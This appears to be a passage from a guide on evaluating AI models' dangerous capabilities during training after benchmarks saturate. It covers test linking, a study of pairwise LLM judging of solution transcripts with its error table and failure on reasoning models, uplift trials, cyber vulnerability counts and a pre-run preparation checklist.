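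Each change of conditions changes the item difficulties and so creates a new test. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores from before and after a change of set-up as two separate sets of results. Within a run, the team can rerun earlier checkpoints under the stricter conditions and link the two sets of scores as above. This takes days, and it is often the fastest option for a team with no harder test ready.

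### Reading how the model solved the items

When two models solve the same item, one may go straight to the answer while the other tries several dead ends first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences can predict ability on harder items.

The study simulated saturation with past models. It grouped releases into six-month periods and used seven or eight models from one period as references for predicting the next. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated items, from a sample of up to 100. The researchers withheld the remaining items from the methods and applied IRT to them to measure each model's true ability.

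The main test covered 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cyber. The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two correct solutions to the same item and picks the one it judges to be from the more capable model. The judge is given each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first or second position cancels out.

Comparisons between reference models show how often the judge prefers the better model for a given gap in ability. Suppose the log-odds of winning rise by 1.5 for each unit of that gap. If a new checkpoint wins 75% of its comparisons with a reference of ability 1.0, the log-odds are 1.1 and its estimated ability is 1.0 + 1.1 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.7. The full method averages these estimates over all the references and benchmarks, giving more weight to more precise ones.

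The baseline assigned every target the average ability of the reference models, because a perfect score on saturated items provides no further information. The table compares the mean squared errors.

| Domain | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cyber | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Average | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The average squared error fell 5.3-fold, which means the typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cyber but not in science or mathematics. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the text or scoring one transcript at a time, did not significantly beat the baseline on average.

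The baseline was also easy to beat because new models are usually stronger than the average of the previous period. A forecast that extended the trend might have closed part of the gap. An error of 0.5 units equals a week's growth in the earlier example, which is small enough to follow a run from month to month but not from day to day.

The method failed on the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judges rated the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the error, but the difference was not statistically significant. In science and mathematics, pairwise judging did not beat the baseline in four of the ten periods.

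This failure matters for a training run because starting reinforcement learning can change how a model works in a similar way. Judges calibrated on earlier checkpoints could underestimate the capabilities of later ones, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. The reference set should include checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning stage of a previous run.

Judges can also favor an answer for reasons other than correctness. In the study's worked example, the judge preferred the longer of two physics solutions because it included a derivation, and missed a mistake in that solution's final answer. A checkpoint might therefore win comparisons only because it has learned to write more explanation.

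The team needs complete logs, because removing the models' reasoning from them raised the cyber error from 0.20 to 0.75, and removing tool use raised it to 0.79. Judging one new checkpoint against eight references on 100 items can require 1,600 comparisons, and pairwise judging was notably more expensive than the other methods in the study. The judge should run in-house for hazardous items.

The study covered neither checkpoints from a single training run nor hazardous biology. For now, transcript judging is more useful for warning that ability is still rising than for concluding that it has stopped rising.

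### Trials with people and evidence from real use

If automated measures can't settle the question, the developer can test directly whether the model helps people by running an uplift trial. Researchers randomly give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how well the two groups do.

Such trials need many participants. If 20% of people succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it, a trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting, training and grading them can take months. The trial also measures one frozen checkpoint, so its results are out of date as soon as training continues.

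Linking helps a developer apply an old trial's result to later checkpoints. If a checkpoint that scored 2.8 on the linked scale clearly helped novices, the developer has good reason to assume that a later one scoring 3.5 does too, unless new safeguards prevent it. A trial that found no benefit at 2.8 offers much less reassurance about a checkpoint at 3.5.

Cyber teams can also look at results from real software, but these depend on effort as well as skill. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations disclosed after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The partners also had up to $100 million in usage credits, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. On the heavily tested curl library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised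 four false alarms. It would be fairer to test an old and a new checkpoint on the same code and budget.

### What to prepare before the run

1. **A harder test in reserve.** Write it, check the answers and calibrate it on outside models. At the rates assumed in the previous section, a team without a reserve must start writing while the current test still has four units of range left.
2. **Shared items.** Put at least 20 of the old test's harder items in the new one, and check during the run that recent checkpoints still fail some of them.
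3. **Saved checkpoints and software.** Save checkpoints more often as the score nears the ceiling. Keep the prompts, tools and grading code that each one needs.
4. **A trigger.** Choose the score or standard error at which the reserve test comes into use, and name the person who makes that decision.
5. **Stricter conditions.** Decide on the number of attempts, the smaller budget and the hints to remove. Run a few early checkpoints under these conditions so that later results have a comparison.
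6. **Complete logs.** Store the reasoning, tool calls and outputs securely, and select reference checkpoints from every stage of a previous run.
7. **A trial plan.** Recruit participants, obtain ethical approval and settle the scoring. Make sure the scale leaves room above the result that would trigger action.
8. **A rule for gaps in measurement.** State how far training may continue without a working test, and when the developer will treat the model as dangerous as a precaution.
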